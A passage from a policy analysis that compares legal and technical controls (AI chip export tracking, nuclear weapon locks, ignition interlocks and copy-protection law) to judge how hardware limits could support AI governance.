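A smuggler could forward the question to a chip in China and send back its answer, but the extra delay would expose the distance.

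This kind of check could also settle disputes that are now hard to resolve. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law. Under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China. If every chip had to answer a signed request, officials could soon find out which ones were still at Megaspeed's sites.

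Location tracking is weaker evidence once someone has extracted a chip's key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest recognising each chip by small physical differences instead of by its key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

A location check also does not show who is using a chip. Fortune (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. A chip in such a data centre would pass every location check. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step towards stopping Chinese companies from renting large clusters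 abroad, which had generally been legal.

The Act would let officials locate diverted chips but not disable them, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* finds that an earlier draft went further and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. If a chip stops responding, officials learn that something is wrong and can question the buyer or refuse to sell it more chips, but a chip already in China would keep running. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and make the chip verify that licence.

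This case carries over to AI governance best, because it involves the same chips that a licensing law would cover. But the evidence only shows how the law failed on its own. Nobody will know how much tracking reduces smuggling until it has run for some time, and even then officials would have to separate its effect from changes in the export rules and in Chinese demand. The checks would also fail to catch a company head who misused chips in the company's own data centre.

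### Nuclear weapons

The US military uses two controls that resemble locks proposed for AI. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers have to turn their launch keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another control centre normally has to send the same command.

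A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The weapon won't arm until somebody enters the right code, which the people guarding the weapon don't have. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

American law required nuclear weapons to stay in American custody, even on allied bases. When members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in 1960, they found allied aircraft on alert with American bombs attached. Custody sometimes amounted to one American sentry with a rifle, who might have stopped a single intruder but not an allied government that had decided to use the bomb.

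President Kennedy responded on 6 June 1962 with National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered permissive links for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Anyone who stole or commandeered a bomb could then do little with it until they got past the lock. The order made the legal rule about custody much harder to break, and it did not rely on the sentry.

Early practice may have been much weaker than the order suggests. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later studied nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the unlock code for those missiles at eight zeros until 1977, because commanders worried more about delay than about an unauthorised launch. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. If Blair is right, the people responsible for the lock installed it as ordered and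 then removed most of its value. A company could do the same with a two-key server by giving both keys to one assistant.

American ballistic-missile submarines had no comparable outside code until the 1990s. The Navy instead required several crew members to cooperate to launch a missile, partly because it feared a submarine might lose contact with the people who held the codes. Emergency access is a problem for AI too, since a lock that fails during a cyberattack could keep a company from using its AI to defend itself.

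There is little evidence that these controls work. No unauthorised launch or detonation is known to have happened since 1962, but none is known to have happened before then either. The locks may have prevented a catastrophe, or they may never have faced a serious attempt.

None of these controls limits the president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Officers check that an order is authentic and can refuse one that is plainly illegal, but nobody else has to agree to the launch. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. The two-person rule makes it hard for a launch officer to act alone, and permissive action links make it hard for a thief to use a stolen weapon. Both also help assure a president that subordinates will act only on orders.

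A similar lock on model weights would therefore leave the head of an AI company in roughly the president's position. It would also protect weights less well than nuclear locks protect bombs, because a thief can copy weights. AI companies also have no equivalent of the separate organisation that designs nuclear locks.

### Alcohol ignition interlocks

The best measurements come from alcohol ignition interlocks in cars. An interlock makes the driver blow into a tube before the engine will start, and requires further breath samples during the journey. It keeps a log that the court or licensing agency can inspect. The law requires convicted drink-drivers to install one, or lets them drive again if they do, and punishes tampering.

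Without the device, the usual legal control is to suspend the driver's licence. Many people drive anyway, because a suspension doesn't stop the car from starting. So researchers can compare drivers restricted only by law with drivers restricted by both the law and the device.

A Cochrane systematic review by Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy (2004) found one randomised trial, of about 1,400 repeat offenders in Maryland. While the programme lasted, drivers assigned to it were 64% less likely to reoffend than the others (95% confidence interval 37% to 79%). Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011) reviewed 15 studies for the US Community Guide, which advises on public health, and found a median reduction in re-arrests of 67% while the device was in the car.

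The benefit disappears once the lock is removed. In the Maryland trial, the relative risk of reoffending after removal was 1.33, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 2.46. This estimate is too uncertain to show that drivers became worse, but it gives no sign that they improved. Elder and colleagues also found that re-arrest rates returned to those of comparable drivers. The lock limited what people could do with the car but did not change their habits. If an AI company installed controls only for the duration of an investigation, the regulator would probably see the benefit end when the controls were removed.

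Few offenders install the device when they have a choice. In Alberta, Voas, Marques and colleagues (1999) found that fewer than one in ten eligible offenders took part. If a share c of offenders install the device and it prevents a share e of their offences, the overall reduction is

c × e,

assuming that people who install it are as likely to reoffend as people who don't. At c = 0.1 and e = 0.67, the programme prevents less than 7% of repeat offences, even though the device works well. A court in Hancock County, Indiana, made house arrest the alternative, and 62% of offenders then installed interlocks. At the same effectiveness, that would prevent about 42%.

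Here the law helps mainly by getting interlocks installed in cars. Statewide studies suggest that broader requirements save lives, although they can't fully separate the effects of interlock laws from those of other changes in policing and drinking. Kaufman and Wiebe (2016) linked laws that require interlocks for everyone convicted of drink-driving with 15% fewer alcohol-related crash deaths. McGinty, Tung and colleagues (2017) found a smaller effect, a 7% drop in fatal crashes involving a driver over the legal limit.

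The interlock comparison is helpful because the driver, like a company head, owns the machine and may want to defeat the lock. Some drivers borrow another car, much as a developer might use chips without a licence check. The comparison is less helpful for judging success, because a two-thirds reduction is excellent for an offence that thousands of people commit every year but poor for an act that could kill thousands if it happened once. An interlock also directly measures what the law limits, alcohol on the driver's breath, while no chip can yet measure whether a model is dangerous.

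### Copy protection and anti-circumvention law

Film and music companies faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when they had to put locks on products in their customers' homes. Congress supported them with section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids breaking a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or supplying tools for doing so. It often applies even if the person never makes an illegal copy.

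The law protected weak locks. The scrambling system on DVDs used short keys, and design flaws made them even easier to guess. In 1999 a program called DeCSS that could unscramble the discs appeared on the internet. The film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for posting it. American courts ordered the magazine to remove the program and to stop linking to copies elsewhere, but copies stayed online.

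The law worked better against companies that wanted to sell DVD-copying tools openly. In 2004 courts stopped 321 Studios from selling its software, and in 2009 a judge blocked RealNetworks' RealDVD. Ordinary customers therefore couldn't buy a DVD copier in a shop from a well-known American company. The law limited the effect of the broken copy protection but didn't repair it or stop determined users.

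No study has cleanly measured the law's own effect. Research on the locks has found that they can reduce sales in one industry and protect revenue in another. Zhang (2018) found that when the major record labels removed copy protection from digital music, sales rose by about 10% on average, presumably because buyers preferred files that worked on any device. Volckmann (2024) studied 86 computer games protected by a stronger system called Denuvo. He estimated that a game lost about 20% of its revenue if its protection failed in the first week, but almost nothing if the protection lasted three months. Section 1201 covered both industries throughout, so it can't explain the difference. The Denuvo result suggests that a lock can be worth having even if somebody will eventually break it, provided most of the harm would come early.

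Much of the harm fell on security researchers. In 2001 Edward Felten's group at Princeton withdrew a paper on flaws in proposed technology for protecting music after the recording industry warned of possible legal action. The group presented it later that year. That summer, FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he gave a talk in Las Vegas about weaknesses in the security of electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted his employer.

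The law also delayed warnings about a danger to the public. In 2005 the Princeton researcher Alex Halderman found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG music discs left customers' computers open to attack. He held back his findings for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about section 1201, and customers went on playing the discs during that time.

Since 2016 a temporary exemption has protected much good-faith security research, and officials must renew it every three years. In 2024 they refused a similar exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI, largely because they thought the obstacles to that research came from companies' control over their own platforms.

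Like the copy-protection law, an anti-tampering law for AI chips would work best against companies that might openly sell modified chips or unlocking services. It would do little against a foreign state. A way to exploit a flaw in a chip's firmware could also spread as DeCSS did. The law should therefore permanently protect people who look for flaws and report them. Outside reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 because the company had given them access, but uninvited researchers would need a legal right to look.

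### Conditions the cases share

The cases suggest that adding a technical limit to a law helps most when the people being restrained don't control the limit. An ignition interlock reports to a court, and a missile launch officer doesn't choose the launch code. Whoever sets the code can still make it worthless, as Blair said the Air Force did. A limit also helps less when people have another way to do the same thing. A driver with an interlock can borrow another car, and everybody can watch a film from one cracked copy.

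Laws support technical limits in different ways. They get interlocks installed in cars, make lock-breaking tools harder to sell, and could turn Nvidia's tracking from a company policy into a legal duty. They are effective only if somebody checks that the lock works in practice, because inspectors who only confirm that a lock is present may be looking at dummy servers.

| Case | Does someone other than the restrained actor control the limit? | Main way around it | Who could notice a failure | Evidence on the pairing |
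|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip exports | Partly; the customer runs Nvidia's tracking software | Using the chips legally placed abroad; extracting a key | Nvidia and Commerce Department auditors | None yet; under paper controls, about 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes for crews and thieves; no for the president | An order from the president; a worthless code | Military inspectors, but few outsiders | No known unauthorised launch, before or after the locks |
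| Ignition interlocks | Yes, a court or licensing agency | Never installing it; driving another car | Officials who read the log | About two-thirds fewer re-arrests while fitted, no lasting benefit |
| Copy protection | Yes at first, but the customer holds the disc or file | One cracked copy or a shared tool | Independent researchers, whom the law discouraged | Fewer openly sold tools; no clean measure of the law's effect |
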